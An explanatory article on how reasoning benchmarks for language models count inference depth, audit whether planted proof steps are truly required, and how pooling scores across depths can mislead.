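# Measuring AI reasoning by inference depth: how benchmarks count required steps, and what falling accuracy on longer chains shows

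## What inference depth is and why benchmarks sort problems by it

Inference depth is the number of successive inference steps between a problem's given facts and its answer. Researchers use it to sort the problems in reasoning tests for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers used to compare models. Most benchmarks give each model a single score, but one sorted by depth gives a separate score for each number of steps, which shows how the model's accuracy changes as problems require more steps.

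### Facts, rules and steps

Three sentences are enough to show the idea. They come from a larger example that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, used to introduce the dataset now known as RuleTaker:

> Bob is big.
> Big people are rough.
> Rough people are green.

"Bob is big" is a fact, and the other two sentences are rules. A query is a statement that the model must judge true or false from these sentences alone. The query "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the model only has to look it up. "Bob is rough" has depth 1 because the model must apply one rule to that fact. "Bob is green" has depth 2. No rule links big directly to green, so the model must first infer that Bob is rough and then apply the other rule to that conclusion.

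Both steps are instances of modus ponens, the rule of deduction that concludes B from "if A then B" and A. When the "if" statement applies to everyone, logicians write the rule as ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), therefore g(a). Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built their PrOntoQA benchmark entirely on this rule because each conclusion can serve as a premise for the next step, so a designer can make the proof as long as the test requires.

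A proof fully records how the answer follows from the facts, and it can branch. In an example from *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), Charlie is blue and big. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone both big and young is quiet. Proving that Charlie is quiet takes three successive steps (kind, young, quiet), and the last also uses the fact that Charlie is big. The depth is 3, though the proof uses five sentences of the problem. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) calls the number of sentences used the proof's length and treats depth as an approximation of difficulty. When a statement has several proofs, designers must also decide which one sets the depth.

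### Queries without a proof, and problems with too much in them

Nothing in the three sentences indicates whether Bob is kind, so "Bob is kind" is unprovable and its correct label depends on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that cannot be proved counts as false, just as a train missing from a railway timetable is assumed not to run. RuleTaker uses this assumption, so "Bob is not kind" is labeled true although no rule or fact supports it. A true label therefore doesn't always mean that a statement is provable. Under the open-world assumption, a missing proof doesn't make a statement false, and such cases get a third label, "unknown". Tafjord and colleagues released their data in both versions.

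An unprovable item has no proof steps to count, so designers assign its depth by convention too. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), for example, uses the number of inference steps from the given facts until the rules yield nothing new. "Bob is kind" has a depth of two because, after two steps, Bob is rough and green and the rules yield nothing more.

Real problems also contain more irrelevant material than this example. A RuleTaker problem typically has 15 to 20 sentences, of which a proof needs between one and six. The rest are distractors, facts and rules that no proof of the answer needs. They guard against shortcuts, which are features of the problem that predict the answer without the intended inference. If every rule in a problem formed a single chain from big to green, a model could do well by guessing that the last property in the chain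 is the answer. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of stories about families, sorts distractors by how they attach to the proof. Some concern people unconnected to the proof. Others branch off from one of the two people in the question and don't rejoin the proof. A third kind forms a detour, a longer route between people already in the proof. Detours complicate the step count because they give the problem a second proof with a different number of steps.

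Accuracy also depends on whether the model answers directly, with just the word "true", or first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, such as "Bob is big, so Bob is rough, so Bob is green, true." In one experiment in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models had to follow an object through a series of rotations and pick its final orientation from 60 possibilities. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 62% right on series of four rotations when it could write out its reasoning. With no chain of thought, or with filler of the same length in its place, no model in the experiment got above 3% on series of any length. Depth curves for direct answers and for chains of thought therefore measure different things, even on identical problems.

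### From family stories to chains of 128 steps

CLUTRR is the oldest of the benchmarks discussed here. Its stories state neither how the two people in the question are related nor the rules of kinship, so a model must already have learned that a father's father is a grandfather. Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories of two to four steps and tested them on stories of up to ten. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased. Crowdworkers with limited time also did worse on longer stories, scoring over 70% up to three steps and 40–50% beyond that, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example.

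A year later, RuleTaker included the rules in each problem and varied them between problems, so a model had to learn to apply whatever rules it was given rather than learn one fixed set. A program derived everything that followed from each set of sentences and used the results to label queries up to depth 5. After training on such problems, RoBERTa, a language model of the period, answered about 99% correctly. Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was "reasoning" and what that would mean for a neural network. ProofWriter then required a proof along with the answer.

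With PrOntoQA, research shifted to general-purpose models that had no special training for the task. Saparov and He gave GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT eight worked examples, then a new problem of one, three or five steps. The best model did well on one-step and three-step problems. On five-step problems, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the sentences appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed. When the problems used true facts about real animals, accuracy did not drop between three and five steps, because the model could use what it already knew to skip steps. This is a good reason to write such problems about "wumpuses" and other invented creatures.

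Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compared 33 reasoning datasets and marked RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA as highly saturated, meaning that models now generally score too well for the tests to distinguish more than barely between them. Their own benchmark, ProofGrid, includes proofs more than 100 steps deep. Of the other datasets they compared that have a depth figure, none goes deeper than 8.

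In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) justify testing at greater depths by pointing out that such queries can be answered by following an algorithm, and that a model with a robust version of the algorithm should keep working beyond the shallow depths of older tests. Their benchmark, ProLong, consists of small programs in the logic language Prolog, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest in half a second. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) uses even longer problems, plain chains of up to 128 applications of modus ponens.

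| Benchmark | Source | Year | Greatest depth | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | Sinha and colleagues | 2019 | 10 | A family relation |
| RuleTaker | Clark and colleagues | 2020 | 5 | True or false |
| ProofWriter | Tafjord and colleagues | 2020 | 5 | A label and a proof |
| PrOntoQA | Saparov and He | 2022 | 5 | True or false, after a chain of thought |
| ProofGrid | Arkoudas and Batzoglou | 2026 | Over 100 | Mainly proofs that a program checks |
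| ProLong | Al-Negheimish and colleagues | 2026 | 22 | Provable or not |
| Logic Chain Breaking Point | Islam and colleagues | 2026 | 128 | True, false or indeterminate |

### What a single score leaves out

One of the RuleTaker models was trained only on queries of depth 0 and 1. On a test that ran to depth 5, its pooled accuracy (correct answers divided by all items) was 63.5%, but it answered almost every item correctly at depths 0 and 1 and did worse than a coin toss from depth 2 on. Anyone who wanted to use the model would need to know about this drop, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

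Sorting problems by depth also doesn't show whether a model that reached the right answer had a valid proof of it. A chain of reasoning forms a valid proof when each intermediate conclusion follows from its premises and supports the next. Suppose the example also states that Bob is round, and a model writes, "Bob is round, round people are green, so Bob is green." The answer is correct and earns full marks, but the proof is invalid because the example contains no rule about round people. Skipping a step is less serious. "Bob is big, so Bob is green" leaves out the middle step, but the conclusion still follows from the sentences given.

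Clark and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by taking true statements that their model had judged correctly and deleting one sentence of the problem at a time. In about 20,500 cases, every proof of the statement needed the deleted sentence, so the model should have changed its answer to false. It did so 81% of the time. In the remaining cases it still called the statement true, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test was about 99%.

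*ProofWriter* also shows that a system can answer correctly while giving an incorrect proof, and that this can happen more often at greater depth. An earlier system, PRover, answered 99.3% of depth-5 queries correctly, as high as its score on easy ones, but only 65.1% of its proofs at that depth were correct, compared with 98.4% at depth 0. The ProofWriter system matched PRover's answer accuracy and did better on proofs, with 86.4% correct at depth 5. The scoring was strict, since one wrong element made the whole proof count as a failure, and longer proofs have more places for an error. Even so, answer accuracy alone would have suggested that depth made no difference.

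Newer models show the same gap between correct answers and correct proofs. Half of the queries in ProLong are unprovable because Al-Negheimish and colleagues altered one fact that the proof needed, and a model that has traced the chain should be able to name that fact. At depth 22, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable. Its stated reasoning named the altered fact in 34 of them, named a different fact that was actually provable in 21, was vague in 15, and gave no reasons in 14. The exact split is uncertain because OpenAI discloses only a summary of the model's reasoning and the researchers used a language model to sort the cases. Still, several models in the study leaned towards "unprovable" as the problems got deeper, and a model that does this will be right about many unprovable queries without finding the altered fact.

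Final answers still provide some evidence of reasoning. Saparov and He compared the accuracy of answers and written proofs across 48 experiments and found that the two agreed fairly well when proofs were allowed to skip steps. They concluded that answer accuracy was a reasonable measure of reasoning. However, their proofs had at most five steps, and a proof passed if it contained a valid path from premises to conclusion, regardless of what else the model wrote. Their results don't show whether the agreement holds at depth 20 or 100.

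When a model answers directly, it leaves no written chain of reasoning to inspect. To try to check the steps anyway, the LogicNLI dataset includes separate questions about each intermediate conclusion. Arkoudas and Batzoglou rightly object that a model may accept every intermediate statement without having used any of them to reach its answer.

A curve of accuracy against depth needs interpretation, and recent curves disagree. Most of the sixteen models that Islam and colleagues tested were still at or near 100% on chains of 128 steps, while most of the eight in ProLong were close to chance beyond depth 10. Every one of those plain 128-step chains has the answer "true", so a model that always replied "true" would do equally well. A model can also produce a falling curve without reading the problem. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports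 that a model that always answered "unknown" in the open-world version of ProofWriter would score 66% at depth 0 and 4% at depth 5. Accuracy might also fall because small errors accumulate from step to step, because deeper problems come with more text, because the model runs out of room to write, or because it never had a method for chaining rules.

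## How the steps a problem requires are counted

In most benchmarks, the depths on the horizontal axis of an accuracy curve come from the program that generated the problems. The program samples a proof of, say, five steps, presents its starting facts and rules as the problem, adds some distractors and records a depth of 5. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) call this planting a proof in *Certify What You Plant*, and point out that it guarantees only that five steps are enough. The program does not check for shorter proofs, so the problem may be solvable in two steps. In that case, a model that does well at depth 5 has shown only that it can manage two steps.

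Juran and colleagues examined eight datasets to find out how many steps the problems actually require. This part of their work uses only logic and no language model, so the results don't go out of date when models improve.

### Four counts that can disagree

Planted depth is the length of the one proof the generator sampled. The other counts are based on all of the problem's proofs. Shortest-proof depth is the number of levels in the shallowest proof, where steps that don't depend on one another share a level. The size of the smallest proof is the minimum number of rule applications in any proof. A mandatory step is a rule application that occurs in every proof of the answer.

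The number of levels and the number of rule applications differ when a proof branches. Suppose Ann is tall and quick, tall people are strong, quick people are fit, and anyone strong and fit is an athlete. Proving that Ann is an athlete takes three applications but only two levels, because "strong" and "fit" can be derived independently.

For a plain chain, all the counts agree, at least at first. Juran and colleagues use a chain with a single fact, a, the five implications a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, and the goal f. If modus ponens is the only rule, the only way to proceed is to infer b, c, d, e and f in that order. The planted depth is five, no proof is shallower or smaller, and all five steps are mandatory.

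Hypothetical syllogism is the rule that lets us infer A → C from A → B and B → C. It is as sound as modus ponens, and people use it all the time. When both rules are allowed, c has two proofs from a, a → b and b → c alone. One uses modus ponens twice, to infer b and then c. The other uses hypothetical syllogism to infer a → c, then modus ponens to infer c. Both take two steps, and they have no step in common.

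The full chain has 42 minimal proofs, meaning proofs with no superfluous step. If the six premises are written in a row, every step, of either kind, joins two neighboring pieces into one, so each minimal proof corresponds to one way of bracketing the row. A block of one, two, three, four or five premises can be bracketed in 1, 1, 2, 5 or 14 ways, respectively. The last step joins a left-hand block to a right-hand block, and the boundary between them can fall in five places. Multiplying the counts for the two blocks at each boundary and adding the results gives (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42.

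Each of these proofs has five applications and uses all six premises, so the problem hasn't become any smaller. But no application occurs in all 42 proofs, so the number of mandatory steps has dropped from five to zero. The final step, for example, can derive f from e and e → f, from b and b → f, or from a and a → f.

The shortest-proof depth also drops, to three. At the first level, a reasoner infers b and merges the other four implications in pairs, into b → d and d → f. It infers d at the second level and f at the third. Each round of merging roughly halves what is left, so the number of rounds a chain needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, as *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* points out. Under these rules, the 128-step chains that Islam and colleagues used have a shortest-proof depth of eight, though a proof still contains 128 rule applications.

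Other problems keep all their steps even when merging is available. Juran and colleagues built one in which the solver must determine whether Kenji is calm. First, Grace isn't busy, and she would be if Tara drank tea, so Tara doesn't drink tea. Second, Jonas studies law, which by another premise means that if Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired. Third, these two results together imply that Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired. Fourth, it follows that Nora is unhappy. Fifth, the problem states that either Kenji is calm or Nora is happy, so Kenji is calm. This is the only minimal proof, and all five steps are mandatory.

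| Count | Chain, modus ponens only | Chain, merging allowed | Kenji problem, merging allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted steps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Levels in the shallowest proof | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Applications in the smallest proof | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimal proofs | 1 | 42 | 1 |
| Mandatory steps | 5 | 0 | 5 |

### Why the rules have to come first

The number of steps a chain requires depends on what counts as a step. Juran and colleagues state the rules they used, rather than trying to pick one correct set, and prove how the counts change under other rules. Adding sound rules can make a mandatory step avoidable but cannot make an avoidable step mandatory.

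Every proof under the old rules is still a proof under the new ones, so the set of proofs can only grow. A mandatory step must occur in every proof, so new proofs cannot make a step mandatory. For the same reason, the minimum proof depth and size cannot increase.

If an audit finds that some proof avoids a step, the finding also holds for any reasoner that has additional rules, but a finding that a step is mandatory holds only for the rules the audit used. A language model need not reason by those rules. When it reads "Big people are rough" and "Rough people are green", it may well merge them into the single rule that big people are green, and so skip a step that the audit counted as mandatory.

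When Juran and colleagues added rules that perform two steps at once, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7. The order of the problems by mandatory steps stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (identical orders would give 1). For shortest-proof depth, the correlation was 0.98. So it is safer to say that one problem requires more steps than another than to give an exact number for either.

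Distractors, much like extra rules of inference, can open a shortcut past a step the problem was built to require, but they can't make an avoidable step necessary. This is because adding facts and rules to a problem never undoes a proof, a property that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) call the monotonicity of entailment in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. The property fails where rules have "not" in their conditions and the closed-world assumption applies, as in part of RuleTaker. There, "If someone is not young then they are kind" stops applying to Bob if a new fact establishes that Bob is young.

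### Certifying that a step is mandatory

Tafjord and colleagues report that some questions in the deepest part of ProofWriter have over 3,000 proofs. Juran and colleagues find the mandatory steps, those that occur in every proof, without listing all the proofs. Their program applies the rules until nothing new follows, then takes any one proof of the goal. Every mandatory step must be in that proof, so the program only has to test the steps in it. It bans each one in turn and applies the rules again. If the goal can no longer be derived, the banned step is mandatory. A five-step proof needs five tests, however many other proofs exist.

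The program exports each result as a certificate that lists the proof and its mandatory steps. A second program, which shares no code with the first, repeats the tests. In a trial, all 540 certificates from nine logics passed. The researchers also tampered with certificates, and the second program caught every change that made one invalid.

The method can handle reasoning that moves forward from premises to conclusions, but not a proof that assumes something for the sake of argument or splits into cases. It also works on a translation of each dataset into formal logic. Juran and colleagues checked the translations by deriving the labels again, and they got the same labels for all 11,376 of the true/false questions they took from ProofWriter. However, a translation can get every label right and still allow different steps from the original.

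For datasets whose rules the method cannot handle, premises are counted instead of steps. A logic solver finds every minimal set of premises that yields the answer, meaning that the answer no longer follows if any premise is removed. This count does not depend on the choice of inference rules, but it gives only the number of sentences a solution needs, not the number of steps.

The same test can screen new problems, and it rejects many of them. With eight planted applications, about half of the problems from an ordinary generator need every planted step. With 30, only 5% do in propositional logic, and 15% in a logic with statements such as "all A are B". Long planted proofs are most likely to contain a step that some other proof avoids, so the depth label is least reliable for the deepest problems, where researchers most want to use it.

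Juran and colleagues therefore build problems backward from the goal, avoid a list of patterns known to have shortcuts, and certify the depth of each result. One of these patterns is modus ponens feeding into modus ponens, which merging always bypasses, so no problem certified under rules that include merging can contain a plain chain, the structure PrOntoQA is based on. Problems with a certified depth of ten are thus a different kind from ten-step chains, and a model's score on one kind need not carry over to the other.

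### What the audits found

The table gives averages per problem for the datasets in which Juran and colleagues could count steps. For Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks, the steps are actions, and a step is mandatory if every successful plan contains it.

| Dataset | Levels in the shallowest proof | Applications in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
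|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | 2.79 | At most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

ProofWriter does well in the audit. It defines a question's depth as the depth of its shallowest proof, so the 5.00 only confirms that the audit's program works. The 4.74 is more informative, because it means a solver can hardly avoid any of the steps. The dataset's weaknesses are that 85–90% of the facts in its problems go unused and that the depth-5 questions use only a few dozen combinations of rule types.

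FLD×2, a collection of synthetic deduction problems designed for training language models, does much worse. A problem labeled depth 5 has about two steps that every proof must take. Part of the gap comes from FLD×2 counting the application of a general statement to an individual as a step, which the audit doesn't, but without those steps the label would still average 4.35. From depth 1 to depth 5, the average number of mandatory steps rises only from 0.84 to 2.08, while the number of minimal proofs rises from about 1 to 3.56. The shortest-proof depth doesn't rise between depths 4 and 5, so a drop in accuracy between those two labels would be hard to attribute to deeper proofs, though the depth-4 sample had only 24 problems and small differences there mean little.

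These figures exclude the 35% of depth-5 problems in FLD×2 whose proofs use assumptions or statements that something exists. It is unknown how many of the steps in those proofs are mandatory.

The figures 4.74 and 2.08 should also be compared with care, because they were calculated under different rules. In the ProofWriter audit, a step means applying one of the problem's own rules to facts. The FLD×2 audit also allowed implications to be merged, because the dataset's original proofs do this. A reasoner that merged ProofWriter's rules could avoid many of the steps that now appear necessary, as in the chain from a to f. Within FLD×2, the result doesn't depend on the exact choice of rules. The dataset's own basic and derived rules gave the same overall result, and adding contraposition (from "if A then B", infer "if not B then not A") lowered the depth-5 figure from 2.08 to 1.37.

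ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which clues determine details such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. In 71% of the cells that the audit could derive, no step is mandatory, meaning that no step appears in every proof. These cells aren't necessarily easy. If a statement has two proofs of ten steps each, with no step in common, it has no mandatory steps, but a solver still has to complete ten steps. The size of the smallest proof accounts for those ten steps.

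Juran and colleagues distinguish several kinds of problem without a mandatory step. In some, the answer is already among the premises, or any of several single steps reaches it. These problems are short by any measure. In the rest, every proof takes at least two steps. Either the same premises combine in different orders, as in the 42 proofs of the chain, or different sets of premises each lead to the answer. The 71% of ZebraLogic cells without a mandatory step include both trivial cells and cells that need at least two steps. The same clues combine in different orders in 33% of all cells, and 6% have more than one sufficient set of clues. The remaining 32% or so, a little under half of the cells without a mandatory step, are given or take one step.

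Solving a whole ZebraLogic puzzle requires all its clues, but filling in a single cell usually doesn't, so a model can get a cell right while ignoring most of the ways the clues interact. Only tests on models can show whether problems with more mandatory steps are harder for them.

Counting premises revealed a similar problem in ProverQA, where a theorem prover had verified both the answers and the proofs. The premises cited in each proof are always sufficient, but a smaller set is also sufficient in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The verification confirmed that the proofs were valid, but nobody had checked for shorter ones. FOLIO, a set of problems written by people, did better in its corrected version, where 93% of the problems that the researchers could analyze had only one minimal set of premises.

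Kim and Schuster's Boxes dataset is about keeping track of changes. Each problem describes the contents of seven boxes, lists a series of operations that put in, remove or move objects, and ends with a question about what one box contains. Kim and Schuster sorted the questions by how many operations had changed that box. In the basic version, a reader can ignore nearly all of the operations, because the last sentence about an object determines where it is. For example, if the last sentence about a key moves it to Box 2, the key is in Box 2, no matter where it was before. Applying this rule to every object gives the exact answer for any number of operations.

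Juran and colleagues instead replaced each operation with "nothing happens" and checked whether the answer changed. When five or more operations had touched a box, its final contents depended on fewer than that in 94% of cases, because later operations had overwritten earlier ones. A harder version of the dataset moves a box's contents without naming them. On that version, the last-mention rule gets 82% right with one operation and 54% with five or more, so a model has to follow the sequence.

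*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found this kind of gap in tests of beliefs about beliefs. The paper considers a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. The wording has four levels, but if all four people watched together as the cake was last moved, that one event settles all four. The paper counts how many different events it takes to settle what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on.

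They applied this count to the most deeply nested questions in three benchmarks. The number of events matched the number of levels in 36.2% of questions in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% (three of 120) in Hi-ToM. In Hi-ToM, going from two levels to four raised the average number of events only from 1.40 to 2.07. A solver could answer 85% of the four-level questions correctly without tracking all four levels, because the right answer was also the answer to a question with fewer levels or was the object's actual location.

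### Depth when there is no proof

For an unprovable item, the certificate is a set of small example worlds in which all the premises hold, which together show that the statement doesn't follow from them. These worlds confirm that the item is unprovable but contain no proof steps to count, so most designers set its depth by imagining how someone would search for a proof.

For a query that cannot be proved, Clark and colleagues imagined a search running backward from the query. Each rule that could produce the query starts an attempt, and each condition in that rule is a branch that needs its own proof. An attempt fails if any branch fails, so its depth is that of its shallowest failing branch. The query is unprovable only if every attempt fails, so RuleTaker records the largest of these depths. Zhang and colleagues word their counting rule almost identically.

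*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* instead counts steps forward from the facts until the rules yield nothing new. Both methods give the same count for provable items, because the shortest proof has the same number of levels in either direction, but their counts can differ widely for unprovable ones.

In the earlier example, Bob is big, therefore rough, and therefore green. Suppose we add the rule "Young people are kind" and the query is "Bob is kind." Searching backward, Bob would have to be young, but no fact or rule makes him young, so the search ends after one step. The forward depth is still 2. If ten more rules extend the chain from green through properties unrelated to being young or kind, the forward depth rises to 12 while the backward depth stays at 1.

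Forward and backward depth are both valid counts. Each measures the effort of one way of searching, and a model may search in another way or not search at all. The choice between them still matters for test design. If designers sort randomly generated unprovable items by backward depth, most of the items have shallow forward searches, and a model can then guess the answer from how soon the rules stop producing new facts.

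In most of their tables, Tafjord and colleagues gave unprovable questions no depth and reported them as a separate group. This makes the curve of accuracy against depth easier to interpret than in RuleTaker, where the score at depth 5 averages over proofs five levels deep and failed searches five levels deep, which are quite different tasks. But with unprovable questions removed, the curve no longer shows whether models get worse at recognizing that a proof is missing as the problems grow.

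Another option is to delete a premise from a provable problem and assign the new problem the depth of the proof that the premise would have completed. Juran and colleagues do this in some experiments, and they concede that this depth doesn't measure how hard it is to show that no proof exists.

### Yardsticks from mazes, networks and programs

Some tests of long reasoning count things other than proof steps. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, ask models to find a path through a network of one-way links, which is equivalent to chaining rules of the form "if A then B". The distance from start to goal is not enough on its own to measure difficulty, because in a network that is a single line, each step has only one option and a model can take it without considering the goal.

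They therefore use lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search needed to tell which first move is right. They also record branching, the number of moves available at the start. In one of their examples, links lead from point 5 to points 3 and 4, from 3 to 6, and from 4 to 1, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The first round of search reaches 3 and 4, which doesn't yet show which move is right. The second reaches 6 through 3. Lookahead and branching are both 2.

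Measuring lookahead exposed a weakness in an older test, NLGraph. Its hard problems have at least 26 points each and look complicated, but their expected lookahead is at most about 1.8, because almost all points are close to each other in random networks with so many links. Lookahead doesn't measure the work of carrying out a plan. A line always has a lookahead of 1, even the longest in Rameshkumar and colleagues' dataset, which has a length of 1,536. Counted by mandatory steps under modus ponens, that line would be among the most demanding problems in the set. They therefore sort their lines by length.

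*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) counts the actions (moving, picking up keys and unlocking doors) on the best route through a maze. It separately measures backtracking, meaning detours to fetch the key for a locked door, and the ratio of irrelevant to relevant facts in the description. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. An action resembles a mandatory step in that a solver can't skip moves along this route. But a move along an empty corridor adds as much to the total as unlocking a door, even though the door may have forced the solver to revise the whole plan.

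The generator in seqBench also records the number of actions after making each maze rather than setting it in advance. The number depends on the size of the maze, the locked doors and chance, so sorting the entire pool by action count would partly compare small mazes with large ones. To avoid this, Ramezanali and colleagues held the maze at 40 by 40 cells with two keys when they tested the effect of more actions.

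The largest step counts are in *LONGREASONARENA* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which measures steps as the lines of code executed when a known solution to a programming exercise runs on a given input. A model has to produce the same output by reasoning. The easiest of the three levels covers 100 to 10,000 executed lines, and the hardest covers 100,000 to a million. At an estimated ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per line, working through a hardest-level problem in full would take at least a million tokens.

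That count has the same weakness as planted depth, on a much larger scale, because it describes one solution and there may be far shorter ones. The unit is also uneven, since a line that sorts a whole list counts the same as a line that compares two numbers. Some answers can also be guessed without doing the full computation. If the task is to find all triplets in a list that add up to zero and there are none, a model can try a few, give up and correctly answer that none exist. Ding and colleagues had a language model write the simplest guessing program it could for each exercise and dropped every sample that the program got right. This removes only the samples that one simple program can guess. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that models may still sometimes find a cleverer method that reaches the answer in a fraction of the lines.

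## How test items are spread over depths and how scores are combined

A benchmark's overall score is the average of the accuracies at each depth, weighted by the share of items at that depth. Two tests with the same kinds of problem can therefore give the same model very different scores. The weights usually result from how designers generated or collected the items, rather than from a deliberate choice.

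### Why most items are shallow

A program that writes random facts and rules and then picks a random query produces few deep problems. Vompa and Tammet, in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, counted such problems by proof depth and found a nearly exact exponential decline as depth increases. The pattern stayed the same when every problem had 30 possible statements, 30 rules and three facts, so it doesn't come from mixing small problems with large ones.

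A query has depth 6 only if the rules still yield something new in the sixth round of inference, and each round depends on the one before. A rule yields something new only if all its conditions hold and its conclusion isn't already known. If each extra round halved the number of suitable statements, a program that produced 64,000 queries at depth 1 would produce 2,000 at depth 6.

The usual remedy is to generate far more problems than necessary and discard most of them. For RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues discarded every random set of facts and rules whose deepest conclusion fell short of the target depth. *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for arithmetic word problems. It controls difficulty roughly through the number of variables, then keeps only the problems with exactly the right number of operations. Filtering for depth also selects for length to some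 extent. Vompa and Tammet's random problems have an average of 35 rules and a maximum of 120 before filtering, and the problems that survive lean towards the maximum.

Problems written by people also tend to need few steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the widely used grade-school math set GSM8K, says its problems take two to eight steps. In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 1,319 test items by the number of arithmetic steps in their solutions. They found that 1,090 items (83%) take one to four steps and only 30 take seven or more. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) counts steps differently and puts 75% of the items at two to four steps and 63 items at seven or more. Its count of long problems is about twice as high, but still very small. Zhou and colleagues, using another counting method, found 26 items with exactly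 eight operations and judged that too few for a meaningful evaluation.

### Pooled and depth-balanced accuracy in RuleTaker

RuleTaker's deepest test set, DMax, shows how much the weight given to each depth can affect a combined score. Clark and colleagues report the number of items at each depth and the accuracy of several models, so the combined scores can be recalculated. The table covers two of these models, one trained only on queries of depth 0 and 1 (the depth-1 model) and one trained on queries up to depth 2 (the depth-2 model). The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

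| Depth | Items | Share of items | Depth-1 model, accuracy | Depth-1 model, correct | Depth-2 model, accuracy | Depth-2 model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 31% | 100% | 6,299 | 100% | 6,299 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 22% | 99.0% | 4,390 | 98.8% | 4,381 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 14% | 36.8% | 1,073 | 98.8% | 2,880 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 12% | 23.1% | 553 | 71.1% | 1,704 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 11% | 11.4% | 243 | 43.4% | 926 |
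| 5 | 2,003 | 10% | 12.3% | 246 | 37.2% | 745 |
| All | 20,181 | 100% | | 12,804 | | 16,935 |

The depth-1 model's pooled accuracy is 12,804 / 20,181, or 63.4%, and the depth-2 model's is 16,935 / 20,181, or 83.9%. The published figure for the depth-1 model is 63.5%. The small difference comes from rounding and from 11 items that are in the published total but not in the counts by depth.

Depth-balanced accuracy is the plain average of the six accuracies:

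- Depth-1 model: (100 + 99.0 + 36.8 + 23.1 + 11.4 + 12.3) / 6 = 47.1%
- Depth-2 model: (100 + 98.8 + 98.8 + 71.1 + 43.4 + 37.2) / 6 = 74.9%

Switching from pooled to depth-balanced accuracy lowers the depth-1 model's score by 16 points and the depth-2 model's by nine, because items at depths 0 and 1 make up 53% of the test and both models get nearly all of those right. The switch makes little difference for a model whose accuracy is nearly the same at every depth. The model trained on queries up to depth 3 scores 98.9% pooled and 98.7% depth-balanced.

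Different weights can also change which system scores higher. *REX* (2023) compared ways of getting a language model to plan, on 30 two-step, 56 four-step and 114 six-step Blocksworld problems. Reflexion, in which the model reviews its failed attempts and tries again, solved 42%, 42% and 30% of them. A search method, REX-UCL, solved 60%, 45% and 20%. Reflexion has the higher pooled accuracy, 35% to 33%, because more than half of the problems have six steps, but REX-UCL scores higher on depth-balanced accuracy, 42% to 38%.

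### How deep items can score far below chance

Half of RuleTaker's labels are true and half are false, so random guessing would get about 50% right. The depth-1 model gets 11.4% at depth 4, far below chance, so it is making the same mistake almost every time rather than guessing.

Clark and colleagues explain the mistake made by a model trained only on depth 0, which scores 10.2% at depth 4. In its training data, a plain statement such as "Bob is green" was true only if the problem contained it word for word, so the model learned to label every other such statement false. This is correct for unprovable statements but wrong for those that can be proved by inference. The model presumably gets denials wrong too. If the rules prove that Bob is green, "Bob is not green" is false, but a model that finds no sentence about Bob being green will label it true. An accuracy near 10% is hard to explain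 unless the model gets both forms wrong. The depth-1 model seems to make the same mistake on statements that take more than one step to prove.

How far the score falls depends on how many items at each depth are provable. For each set of facts and rules, Clark and colleagues wrote two questions about a provable statement at every depth, one asserting it and one denying it. They then added up to the same number of questions about unprovable statements, whatever their depths. If half of all the items are provable, there would be about 1,680 provable items at each depth, making up 27% of the items at depth 0 and 84% at depth 5. The extra items at shallow depths would then all be unprovable.

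A model that treats every item it can't prove as unprovable is right only on those that are. By the same estimate, the share of unprovable items falls from 42% at depth 2 to 16% at depth 5, while the depth-1 model's accuracy falls from 36.8% to 12.3%. Most of that decline probably comes from the mix of items, since the model could do neither two-step nor five-step proofs.

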